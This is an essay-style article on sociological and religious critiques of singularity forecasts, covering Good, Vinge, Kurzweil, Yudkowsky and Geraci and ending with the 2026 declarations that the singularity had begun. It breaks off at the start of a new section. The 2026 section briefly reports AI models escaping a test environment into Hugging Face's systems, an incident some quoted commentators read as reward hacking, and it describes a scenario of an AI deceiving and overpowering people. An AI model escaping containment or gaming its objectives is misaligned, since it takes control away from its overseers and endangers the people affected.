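# The singularity as a belief system: sociological and philosophical critiques of singularity forecasting

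## What singularity forecasts claim and who makes them

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to predict or control. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity" for what would follow from such machines. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a general audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In 2026 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and other leaders of AI companies said the singularity had started.

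Sociologists, scholars of religion and philosophers have answered that such forecasts work as a belief system, or that they show hubris. A belief system is a connected set of beliefs, values and practices that a group maintains together. The beliefs may still be true, since people can hold a true belief for communal reasons. Showing that singularity forecasts belong to a belief system is therefore not enough to show that they are false or unfounded.

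### Three claims under one name

The argument that most technical discussion goes back to is Good's. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
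4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the definition. If people designed the first such machine, then a machine that is better than people at design can presumably improve on itself. Step 4 also requires each machine to be enough of an improvement to produce the next one, and if the gains shrink from round to round, total improvement could approach a limit. Good wrote that this step would "unquestionably" follow, whereas later modellers of self-improvement have tried to quantify it.

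The four steps don't establish when, or whether, anyone will build the first machine. In a separate forecast, Good thought it more probable than not that the machine would be built within the twentieth century. He also expected its designers to need a better understanding of the human brain or human thought. His paper opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". His famous remark that this would be the last invention people need ever make applied only if the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

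Vinge cared more about what people could know in advance. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that greater-than-human intelligence would mark a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, he argued, whereas people can run "what ifs" in their heads, and a mind that ran them far faster would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals. He listed four ways such intelligence could arise: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

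Vinge described what the world should look like if this forecast was wrong, perhaps because single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed or because the philosophical arguments against machine minds succeed. Hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, he wrote, and people would own some very powerful machines, but the runaway would never come. He was much more confident that nobody could deliberately prevent it. Every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage, he argued, that a country that banned the work would only ensure that someone else got there first.

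Kurzweil argues that technological change feeds on itself and follows a smooth exponential path, so forecasters can extrapolate it to predict dates. He predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity, when human and machine intelligence merge, by 2045, and he repeated both dates in 2024. He describes the singularity as a period of very rapid change rather than a single moment.

These claims conflict more than their common name suggests. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI researcher who himself expects an intelligence explosion, divided them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim. The core claims support one another, but the strong claims do not. The core claims are that change accelerates, that minds smarter than ours would make the future very strange, and that smarter minds could build still smarter ones. In his example of a conflict between the strong claims, someone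 describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts Vinge's strong claim, that nobody can outguess a superhuman mind, and Good's, that progress would leave the old curve as soon as machines did the research. Good's view is also in tension with Vinge's, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out, because a forecast that intelligence will climb rapidly towards its physical limits is itself a prediction about what happens after superhuman minds arrive.

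Writers often mix these claims. Vinge based his dates largely on the steady trend in computer hardware, took the idea of runaway self-improvement from Good, whom he quotes at length, and added the limit to prediction himself. This mixing makes the forecasts harder to debate. Evidence that exponential curves usually flatten does little to refute Good's feedback loop, and defenders who retreat from Kurzweil's dates to Vinge's unpredictability are defending a different claim.

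Yudkowsky also listed a fourth meaning, which he called "Apocalyptism", the notion that a bunch of nerds expect something huge but unspecified to happen and that this is "geek religion". He complained that people who say this usually haven't encountered any of the actual theses. He required a thesis about the singularity to have premises and a conclusion, and it seems reasonable to hold the critics to the same standard.

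### Takeoff speed and mind uploading

People who expect an intelligence explosion still disagree about takeoff speed, which is how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky has argued that the jump will be sudden and start in one place, while the economist Robin Hanson expects a more gradual process spread across many actors. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considers an explosion very likely but predicts a slow takeoff.

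Mind uploading means transferring or copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer. The usual proposal is whole brain emulation, which involves scanning a brain in detail and then running a working model of it. Uploading often appears alongside the three claims above, though none of them requires it, for two reasons. Uploaded people who run at high speed would be another route to superhuman intelligence, and a copied mind might outlive its body. Scholars of religion have focused mostly on the second reason.

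### Singularitarianism

Somebody can accept the forecast of a singularity without joining a movement that has members, aims and duties. Mark Potts, who wrote under the name Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes the concept of a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) deliberately changed the meaning to "the partisans of the Singularity", people who think it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology and who work to that end.

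Four of the principles define a singularitarian as someone who has some view of what the singularity is, acts to bring it about, treats it as a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event", and wants it for everyone rather than as a private escape. Yudkowsky was strict about the third point. People who privately identified the singularity with Armageddon were welcome only if they kept the two terms separate and kept the belief to themselves. He worried that the idea was powerful enough for others to hijack. He also wrote that the principles "surely are not articles of faith", since anyone could challenge or renounce most of them without losing status.

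The remaining five principles describe what members tend to think. Under "Apotheosis" Yudkowsky wrote of endless growth for every human being, "life without bound, without end", and of working to stop all the suffering in the world. He added that this could never be a promise and might be unattainable. Under "Solidarity" he argued for creating the singularity "as fast as possible". He reasoned that somebody would eventually build either a superintelligence or a superweapon, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also argued that delay would condemn people now living to die of old age. He even said that a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity might still be a goal worth sharing.

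Singularitarianism, as the document presents it, seems to fit the definition of a belief system given earlier. The document ties a factual expectation to a set of values and a duty to act, and Yudkowsky wrote it partly to make the community more cohesive and, to some extent, "to shape Singularitarians by shaping the meme". The best evidence against this reading is his principle of Independence, which makes being a singularitarian a personal decision and denies that he, Vinge or any institution has authority over the rest. But a loose community can still maintain a belief system, and its looseness is a stronger reason not to call it a church. The label has also lasted. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* describes the position as "an integrated set of views" about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, and its author prints "singularitarian"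 on a business card.

Hoping to hasten a benevolent superintelligence, Yudkowsky helped to set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Within eight months he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not bring benevolence, and he turned to the problem of making AI friendly. In the 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he already recalls a time when he was sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". On his website he now calls all his work dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". But in 2007 he was still defending the prediction of an intelligence explosion, even though he no longer felt a duty to hasten it. An attack on the early movement's values therefore does not settle whether its central prediction is sound.

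### The declarations of 2026

Until recently, almost everyone who discussed the singularity put it in the future. *AI singularity explained*, a July 2026 article by Shivam in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, traced how that changed. On 20 May, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity" and described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. On 22 July, Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. On 25 July, Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and this affected how people interpreted his remark.

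Altman's claim was milder than it sounded. He described "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point, which is closer to Kurzweil's picture than to Good's. In a June 2025 essay, which Shivam quotes, he had claimed only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves its own successors. He had distinguished this early form from a system that updates its own code entirely on its own. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, went further and dated the start of the singularity to 1 January 2026.

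Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the most developed declaration on 17 October at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. "The singularity is here," he told the economists and bankers. In the published text, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, Clark (2026) said that the year had brought "convincing evidence". He pointed to AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He said that Anthropic's researchers produced almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He expected AI to reverse a half-century decline in research productivity, which had fallen while the number of researchers grew.

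Clark quoted Vinge but defended a weaker claim. He used "the singularity" to mean AI that speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. Kahn (2026) defines it similarly in *Welcome to the singularity*, a *Fortune* feature of 21 November. Vinge argued that human forecasts would fail once greater-than-human intelligence drove progress, whereas Clark used his lecture to forecast what the progress would bring. The weaker claim could easily be true while all three older claims remain undecided.

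More claims followed in late November. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about where the zeros of a certain function lie. Two days later Musk posted "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", in the English wording given at the top of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The same day Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", but he meant it as a warning. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that he urged the industry to leave its "default path", and noted that nobody had yet verified Alpöge's proof. By 27 November VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described the proof as machine-verified.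 It said this was "not yet" a post-human singularity, because people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, but that "the threshold has clearly been crossed".

### Replies to the declarations

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the July claims too vague to take seriously. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complained that, as far as he knew, none of the speakers had defined the term. He then tried several definitions himself. If the singularity means technology beyond human control, he argued, it has not arrived, because people can still switch the systems off, and a person at OpenAI had launched the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, with the ordinary safeguards disabled. If it means a merger of humans with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil has said, that has plainly not happened either. To test Good's version, Marcus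 used ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. An AI as good as the best human should be able to do them all, but by his count current systems could do no more than two.

The complaint about definitions was fair in July. Clark has since supplied one, so the objection to him now has to be that his definition is too easy to meet. The count of two in ten also predates the November mathematics. Some of the other evidence seems irrelevant. Marcus emphasized employers who boast of cutting staff with AI and then quietly rehire, which undermines the sales talk but has little bearing on Good's loop or Vinge's horizon. He did accept that superintelligence may come some day, most likely after this decade, and called Hassabis's "foothills" the safer statement.

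Other sceptics pointed out that the machines' abilities are uneven. El Cronista reported that when Musk made his November claim, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, replied that there was still no car able to drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, who say there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". This unevenness is evidence against a sweeping announcement of superintelligence, but it weakens Good's argument less, because the loop in steps 3 and 4 needs machines that are better than people at designing machines, and such machines could still be bad at driving.

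Much therefore depends on whether AI already does AI research by itself. Shivam treats this as a threshold that one can in principle check, and gathers evidence from the summer of 2026 that it had not been reached. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents closed 97 per cent of the available performance gap on a safety research problem, where two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and Anthropic said that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met, since Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of his company's research by March 2028.

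Among the outside commentators Shivam quotes from Business Insider interviews, only the author James Barrat agreed with Altman. Barrat cited the Hugging Face break-in as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge interpreted the same incident as reward hacking, in which a system pursues its assigned score in ways nobody intended. Under that interpretation, the models never set a goal of their own.

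The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that anyone could be sure of the moment the singularity begins. He compared it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller can pass the point of no return without noticing. He saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in current systems, because they do not keep learning as they work. In remarks that The Week also carries, he said that using them is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". His black hole comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea of a threshold that anyone can check. If he is right, people living through the singularity could, for a while, have much the same evidence as people who wrongly believe they are.

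## The comparison with apocalyptic religion

The black hole comparison goes back to 1983, when Vinge likened the coming change to the knotted space-time at the centre of one. Critics of singularity forecasts more often draw their comparisons from the Bible. Charles Stross's 2005 novel *Accelerando* has a line dismissing the singularity as "Christian mystic rapture recycled for atheist nerds", and "rapture for nerds" has become the stock joke about it. Many evangelical Christians believe that at the rapture God will take the faithful up to heaven.

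The joke that the singularity is a religion contains no argument for the comparison, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about talk of "geek religion". Robert Geraci, a scholar of religious studies, offered an argument based on apocalypticism, the expectation that a transformed world will soon replace a corrupt or limited one.

### Four elements

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, picked out three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers felt alienated within the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traced the alienation in modern books about AI to a fourth element, dualism, which here means a sharp split between a valuable mind and a burdensome body. His main texts were popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Kurzweil. The argument runs roughly as follows:

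1. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic movements shared a small set of features.
2. Moravec's and Kurzweil's books contain a close counterpart to each feature.
3. Both men wrote in a culture that apocalyptic religion had long influenced. In Japan, where the religious background is different, people hope for different things from robots.
4. So apocalyptic religion helps to explain why these authors hope for what they do, and why the public listens.

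Geraci's conclusion is about the causes and influence of these ideas. He thinks they matter to public debate whether or not they are plausible, so he doesn't offer his argument as a refutation. Whether a belief's origins can discredit it is a separate question.

The second premise depends on how closely the passages match, and they match only loosely on dualism. In texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, the great conflict is between good and evil, and God is about to win it. Moravec and Kurzweil instead contrast mind with body. Kurzweil writes that people "don't always need real bodies", and both men hold that a person is a pattern in the brain, so an exact copy would be as good as the original. This is dualism about what is worth keeping, but both men are still materialists about what exists, because the pattern needs some matter to run on.

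Alienation fits the comparison better, though its source is different. Ancient apocalyptic writers were distressed by injustice, because good people suffer while evil prospers. Moravec is troubled by the limits of human capacity. People learn slowly, forget quickly and then die, and he calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. Most medical research starts from a similar complaint, so this kind of alienation can't by itself distinguish an apocalyptic movement from ordinary ambition.

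The new world is the closest match with apocalyptic religion. Kurzweil expects the "dumb" matter of the universe to turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Moravec imagines robots that spread through space and leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". Before that, machines would give people a life of ease that Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden. Both writers treat the outcome as inevitable, much as ancient believers thought that God had fixed the end in advance, but they attribute it to evolution instead of God. Only part of this is imminent. Kurzweil expects the singularity in 2045, but the conversion of the cosmos would come later because the robots would first have to travel through space.

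In this comparison, the counterparts of purified bodies are uploaded minds, which would live first in robots and later in virtual bodies. With enough computing power, uploaded minds could "resurrect" the dead by simulating them. Ancient believers expected glorified, angelic bodies for eternity, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil envision people eventually doing without physical bodies. Geraci notes exceptions among the lesser authors of the genre. Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies, and David Levy doesn't say precisely whether or how anyone will upload their mind.

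Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion at the University of Fribourg, points out that in the Jewish and Christian traditions salvation depends on God's judgement of a person's conduct. Singularity writing has no equivalent of this judgement. The singularity would bring immortality to everyone then alive, and the physicist Frank Tipler extends this to everyone who has ever lived. In the ancient texts, the judgement puts right the suffering of the good. By omitting it, the modern books keep the ancient hopes for a new world and endless life but drop much of the moral reasoning behind them.

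### From resemblance to influence

Two belief systems can resemble each other without any contact between them, particularly when both concern death. One example comes from Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, who led a research project at Arizona State University on transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to overcome human limits. She does not mean it as an objection. The Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov, who died in 1903, wanted humanity to unite to raise the dead through science, and Kurzweil has talked about using technology to bring back his father. Tirosh-Samuelson allows that Kurzweil may not have known the details of Fedorov's theology. If so, the two men came to the same hope separately.

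The argument therefore needs a history of how the ideas travelled. The historian David Noble offered the longest one in *The Religion of Technology*, where he argued that Western Christians had for centuries treated technology as a means of salvation. They hoped to use it to recover the perfection that Adam lost and to prepare for the millennium, Christ's thousand-year reign on earth. Geraci cites Noble for the point that Western technology once had openly religious purposes, and thinks these have more recently been disguised. If Noble is right, engineers who hope for immortality are continuing an old tradition. But that tradition is behind so much of Western technology that it can't explain much about one particular forecast, and most of the people in it never imagined machines that design better machines.

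Krüger proposes a more specific source for singularity thinking, the Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Teilhard described an evolution from matter to life to mind that ends when all life converges in an "Omega Point". Kurzweil later divided cosmic history into six stages: matter, life, brains, technology, the fusion of human and machine intelligence, and the spread of that intelligence through the universe. Krüger finds four of these stages in Teilhard, although Kurzweil does not give his sources. Tipler borrowed from Teilhard openly. In Krüger's account, the ideas also passed through the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and New Age thought before they reached Moravec and Kurzweil.

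Three of the four shared stages are weak evidence of borrowing, because matter, life and minds did appear in that order and any history of the universe would list them that way. The last stage is stronger evidence, because nothing in the fossil record or the computer industry suggests that the cosmos will become a single thinking being.

Krüger traces Kurzweil's law of acceleration to the Enlightenment. Eighteenth-century writers already held that progress was a law of nature and that it was speeding up, so people who believed this expected to see the benefits in their own lifetimes. Some of these writers, such as Condorcet in France, were hostile to the Church, but most of those in Britain and America, including the chemist and clergyman Joseph Priestley, thought that progress was God's plan for humanity.

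Scholars still disagree about whether the modern idea of progress is Christian hope in secular form. The philosopher Karl Löwith thought it had grown out of the Christian story of salvation. The philosopher Hans Blumenberg objected that it had developed independently and in opposition to theology, and that people who speak of "secularization" read a hidden theological meaning into everything modern. If Blumenberg is right, singularity forecasts could owe their confidence to the Enlightenment and only some of their imagery to Christianity, which would make the third premise much weaker than it looks.

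Geraci's best evidence is the comparison with Japan. Shinto recognizes *kami*, a sacred power, in natural objects and in things people make. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, though he denied that anyone can be sure a robot will become conscious. Popular Japanese books present robots as partners in this world rather than as a means of leaving it.

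This is the right kind of test because it checks whether the hopes change when the religion does. But it is only one comparison, and Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion. Geraci acknowledged this limit, calling for considerably more data and admitting that nobody knew how Indian traditions might affect robotics. He has since written a book that compares India with the United States. ThePrint's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an extract from the book, adds the Cold War as a cause, because American conflict with the Soviet Union produced anxieties that appeared in both science and religion. This addition makes the explanation more believable but reduces the role of ancient theology in it.

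He also conceded that nobody could have predicted from a study of ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots, although he found the connection clear in hindsight. An explanation that works only in hindsight may still be true, but it is hard to test, because a scholar who already knows the outcome can usually find a precedent for it.

### Kurzweil's appeal to data

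Kurzweil would say that the comparison with religion is irrelevant because his forecasts come from measurements. He thinks people doubt them because they picture history as a straight line, when it follows an exponential path he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns.

The appeal to data on computing power is a good reply to someone who infers that the singularity won't happen because it resembles the Second Coming, since chip performance doesn't depend on anyone's religious beliefs. It is a weaker reply to Geraci, because an inherited hope can still draw a person to real data or lead them to extend it. The data also cover only part of the forecast. A chart of computing power bears on when machines will have a certain capacity. It can't show that a copied mind would be the same person as the original, or that the universe will wake up, and these are the parts of the forecast that look most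 religious.

### Hopeful and catastrophic forecasts

Many people who expect superhuman AI now fear that it will kill everyone. Critics often compare them to apocalyptic believers, as they do people who look forward to the singularity. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, uses terms from Christian theology to distinguish kinds of millennial expectation. Premillennialists expect the world to get worse until Christ returns and establishes his kingdom, which encourages them to wait. Postmillennialists expect Christ to return only after people have gradually built the kingdom, so they have work to do.

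Kurzweil is close to a postmillennialist because he expects steady human progress to bring about a new age. The young Yudkowsky was close to one too, and wrote of a duty to create the singularity as fast as possible. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) describes the current version of this hope, in which technology will fix a broken world, a body bound to die and a mind trapped in matter. Thelot also describes the "doomer" scenario, in which a system smarter than any human deceives or overpowers people and then destroys them all.

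The doomer scenario fits the four elements badly. It has an imminent end, but no purified bodies and no better world. Nor does it require a complaint about the human body, since those who hold it mostly want people to go on living. It isn't premillennial either, because a premillennialist expects a kingdom after the disaster. The scenario is apocalyptic only in the everyday sense of predicting a great catastrophe, as a warning about nuclear war also does.

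Another difference is that ancient apocalyptic writers believed God had settled the outcome, while people who warn about extinction usually do so because they think others could still prevent it. Their forecasts are closer to safety warnings than to prophecies. Hughes's distinction therefore counts against using one label for both camps. Yudkowsky moved from one camp to the other, and a critic could reply that people do this easily. But he gave up only the premise that great intelligence brings benevolence, which is compatible with reasoning about the problem.

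### The fear of death

Even if the historical links are weak, people might believe in the singularity because they don't want to die, which is also why many have adopted religious beliefs. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot discusses this explanation in *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?* (2012). She also finds religious language in Kurzweil's prose. He writes that the singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly, and she compares this to a prayer in which Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century theologian, says that the light in which God dwells is too bright for him.

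According to the fear-of-death account, believing that they will survive death relieves people's fear of it. Those who no longer accept a traditional afterlife lose this relief, and belief in uploading offers it again in terms that a materialist can accept. If so, at least some of the appeal of this belief, and perhaps some of people's confidence in it, comes from the comfort and not from the evidence.

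The account is plausible, but it is a claim about motive, which similar language can't establish. Anselm's image is a natural one for anything too great to grasp, and Vinge meant something different when he said that human models would fail beyond a certain point. The believers' own statements are better evidence. Moravec's remarks on the waste of death and Kurzweil's wish to see his father again suggest that they are concerned about death. But both men are unusually prominent and may not be typical of the people who accept their forecasts.

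To support the general claim that fear of death influences singularity forecasts, researchers would need to find that people who fear death more also expect the singularity sooner, or with more confidence, than others who have seen the same technical evidence. Even then, the influence could run the other way, because someone who expects death to become optional by 2045 has a new reason to dread dying before then. An experiment could help separate these explanations, for example by reminding some participants of their mortality and then asking all of them when they expect the singularity. If the claim is right, the effect should also be stronger for forecasts that promise mind uploading than for forecasts of machine intelligence alone.

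The limited evidence is mixed. William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist who supports transhumanism, has tried to document that people with traditional religious beliefs are more critical of human enhancement. This pattern would fit the theory that uploading is a substitute for heaven, but it could also arise simply because their churches disapprove of enhancement. The theory does not easily explain Mormon and Buddhist transhumanists, who already have a religion and want the technology as well. It also does not easily explain people who expect AI to exterminate humanity, since that belief does little to relieve the fear of death.

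In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, an essay published by The Free Press, Balwit (2026) rejects the idea that AI researchers are filling a "God-shaped hole". Balwit, who is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI workers are less religious than other Americans, but that their days are largely "good and full" and their work already gives them meaning. She is well placed to observe them, but she has an interest in how outsiders see her colleagues, and people are not always aware of their own motives, let alone those of their friends.

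### Whether it is a religion depends on the definition

Scholars generally define religion either functionally, by what a belief does for people, or substantively, by its content, such as gods or the supernatural. Whether singularity forecasts count as religious depends on the definition.

The case for calling transhumanist groups religious is fairly strong under a functional definition. Geraci borrows one from David Chidester, a historian of religions, who sees religion as the way people work out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanist groups plainly do this. Chidester also uses the term "authentic fake" for practices that are fraudulent but still serve real religious functions by giving people meaning, community and a sense of transcendence. Geraci applies the term to the transhumanists who follow Moravec and Kurzweil.

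Tirosh-Samuelson similarly calls transhumanism a "secularist faith" because it takes over religious themes and treats technology as a means of salvation. She says it has leaders, authoritative texts, moral ideals and a story about the end of history, but she expects it to develop its own rituals only in the future. She finds a precedent in the biologist Julian Huxley, who published *Religion without Revelation* in 1927 and coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957.

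The functional case, however, is about people rather than propositions. The forecast serves as something like a religion for someone who finds purpose and companionship in working towards the singularity, as the *Singularitarian Principles* encouraged readers to do. It doesn't play that role for an economist who reads Good's argument and accepts the same forecast, but only assigns it a probability.

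Functional definitions of religion are also broad. A post in The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of transhumanism, recalls that people used to call environmentalism a religion in the same way. The post accepts that transhumanism qualifies if religion just means a strongly held guide to life that depends on faith, but it compares relying on that definition to offering Coke as a substitute for red wine because both are dark and drinkable.

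The post proposes a substantive definition instead. Biblical religion is about a God who created the world, acts in it and expects people to behave in certain ways. Most transhumanists believe in no such God and admire pride, whereas the Bible teaches humility. In the comments, Gubrud answered with a long list of parallels, in which evolution is the creation story, a super-AI is the coming saviour or destroyer, and cryonics, the freezing of the dead, is the correct way to treat a corpse. The author replied that the definition was deliberately narrow, and that the term "religion" becomes less useful the more broadly it is applied.

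That definition seems too narrow, because requiring a creator God with expectations would exclude many forms of Buddhism. A more common definition requires only belief in gods or the supernatural, and only some singularity writers meet it. Good's argument involves neither, because his ultraintelligent machine is a product of engineering. The same is true of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. Moravec calls the future he describes "supernatural", but robots and computers would bring it about. Kurzweil is a borderline case, since he expects the universe to become a single conscious being and, on Krüger's reading, equates that being with God. This God appears only at the end of history and has given people no rules for behavior. Tipler's theory clearly meets the definition, because he identifies the final state of the universe with God and also makes God its original cause.

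This is a problem for anyone who calls singularity forecasting a religion as a criticism. Most singularity forecasts do not depend on a supernatural agent, so they count as religion mainly under functional definitions, which imply nothing about whether the forecasts are true. The label would be a serious objection if the forecasts did depend on such an agent, because no amount of hardware data could then support them. The criticism therefore relies on a functional definition to classify the forecasts as religion, but its conclusion follows only if religion is defined by belief in the supernatural.

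Some transhumanists readily accept the religious label. Gregory Jordan urged his colleagues in 2006 to define transhumanism as a religion because it offers direction and purpose, though he wanted it to be free of dogma. The Mormon Transhumanist Association was the first religious affiliate of the World Transhumanist Association, and its president has called Mormonism the most transhumanist religion, partly because Mormons believe that human beings can progress eternally. Kurzweil has written of the need for a new religion. Others reject the label, as Yudkowsky does in his *Principles*. Bostrom avoids the word "singularity" because of its utopian and quasi-religious associations.

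Krüger thinks the dispute rests on too simple a split between science and religion. Secular transhumanists want to keep religion out so that their forecasts look purely scientific, while some theologians call transhumanism a "pseudo" religion to keep the real one pure. Each side relies on the other to define itself. A third group, which has existed since at least the eighteenth century and includes Priestley and the Mormon transhumanists, regards progress and providence as compatible. Krüger makes a good case that historians shouldn't classify every author as either scientific or religious. But a reader deciding whether to believe a forecast still has to examine its parts separately, because a single book can combine a testable claim about computing with a hope that no measurement could support.

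### The comparison in 2026

When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University before 2010, many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, although Moravec had worked there. He concluded that robotics research did not depend on such promises. He applied the comparison to a set of popular books and their influence, but commentators now apply it to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems.

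In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, the historian Nils Gilman (2026) introduces a conversation with Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly, who is a Christian, sees some truth in the phrase "rapture of the nerds". He says people talk as if AI will either make everyone immortal or kill everyone, with "nothing in between". He expects slow and uneven improvement that creates new problems.

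Kelly also argues that every moment on an exponential curve looks like the one just before takeoff. This is correct for a pure exponential. If a quantity grows as *e*^(*kt*), where *t* is time and *k* a constant, shifting the curve in time only multiplies it by a fixed number, so its shape is the same from every point. Someone who feels that the great change is about to start would have felt the same a decade earlier. This argument counts against Kurzweil, whose singularity is a stretch of an exponential, but doesn't apply to Good, who predicted that the curve itself would change once machines did the designing.

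Gilman goes further than Kelly. He draws on Eric Voegelin, a German-American political philosopher who accused modern political movements such as fascism and Marxism of trying to "immanentize the eschaton", which means to treat the last judgement as something people can carry out within history. Gilman sees the same pattern in AI companies, where a small group of initiates believes it is overseeing a technical process that will soon end in superabundance or extinction. He thinks the chief executives see their missions in "literally messianic terms".

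Some of Gilman's own evidence doesn't fit the comparison. He quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of extinction this decade above ten per cent. Gilman ridicules such numbers as invented, and their basis is unclear. But people who give odds of that size leave considerable room for other outcomes, which prophets do not usually do. The comparison is also hard to refute if hope and fear both count as evidence for it.

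In *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, an August 2026 column for the Washington Post, Geoff Shullenberger likens Silicon Valley to the "burned-over district", the part of New York State where religious revivals followed one another in the early nineteenth century. The race between Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI reminds him of feuding splinter sects as much as of business competition. He attributes this new faith to a shift in the technology industry, which used to deal in means and, with AI, has turned to ultimate ends. As evidence he quotes the teenage Yudkowsky, who called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life".

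The idea that means have turned into ends is useful because it gives people applying the functional definition something specific to look for, but the evidence for it is weaker. Yudkowsky disowned his writings from that period long ago, and he now opposes the companies' work. The story of a secular beginning is also doubtful. Shullenberger illustrates it with IBM's pavilion at the 1964 World's Fair, which advertised computers as practical problem-solvers, but a year later Good wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine.

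Balwit in effect accepts the comparison under the functional definition of religion but not under the substantive one. She reports that "building God" is a running joke at parties in the San Francisco area, but that nobody she has met thinks they are making something divine. They use the phrase to mean a system that could become, for practical purposes, all-knowing or all-powerful. Yet she also writes that a community of materialists has ended up inside something with "many of the working parts of a faith".

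The companies' behaviour also has a non-religious explanation. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher whom Gilman cites, says that the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed but continue because of competitive pressure. Each company believes that if it stopped, a less careful rival would build superintelligence first. Vinge made the same argument about countries in 1993. Competition can explain why a company that expects superintelligence keeps working on it, but not why so many people there expect it.

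## How institutions, money and publicity sustain the forecast

Sociologists of technology have tried to explain how large numbers of people come to expect something that nobody has built. They study what a promise does in the present for the people who make it and the people who fund it. Their explanation requires only a long wait for results and organizations that have to raise money in the meantime, so it doesn't depend on ancient texts or the fear of death.

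### How a promise keeps itself going

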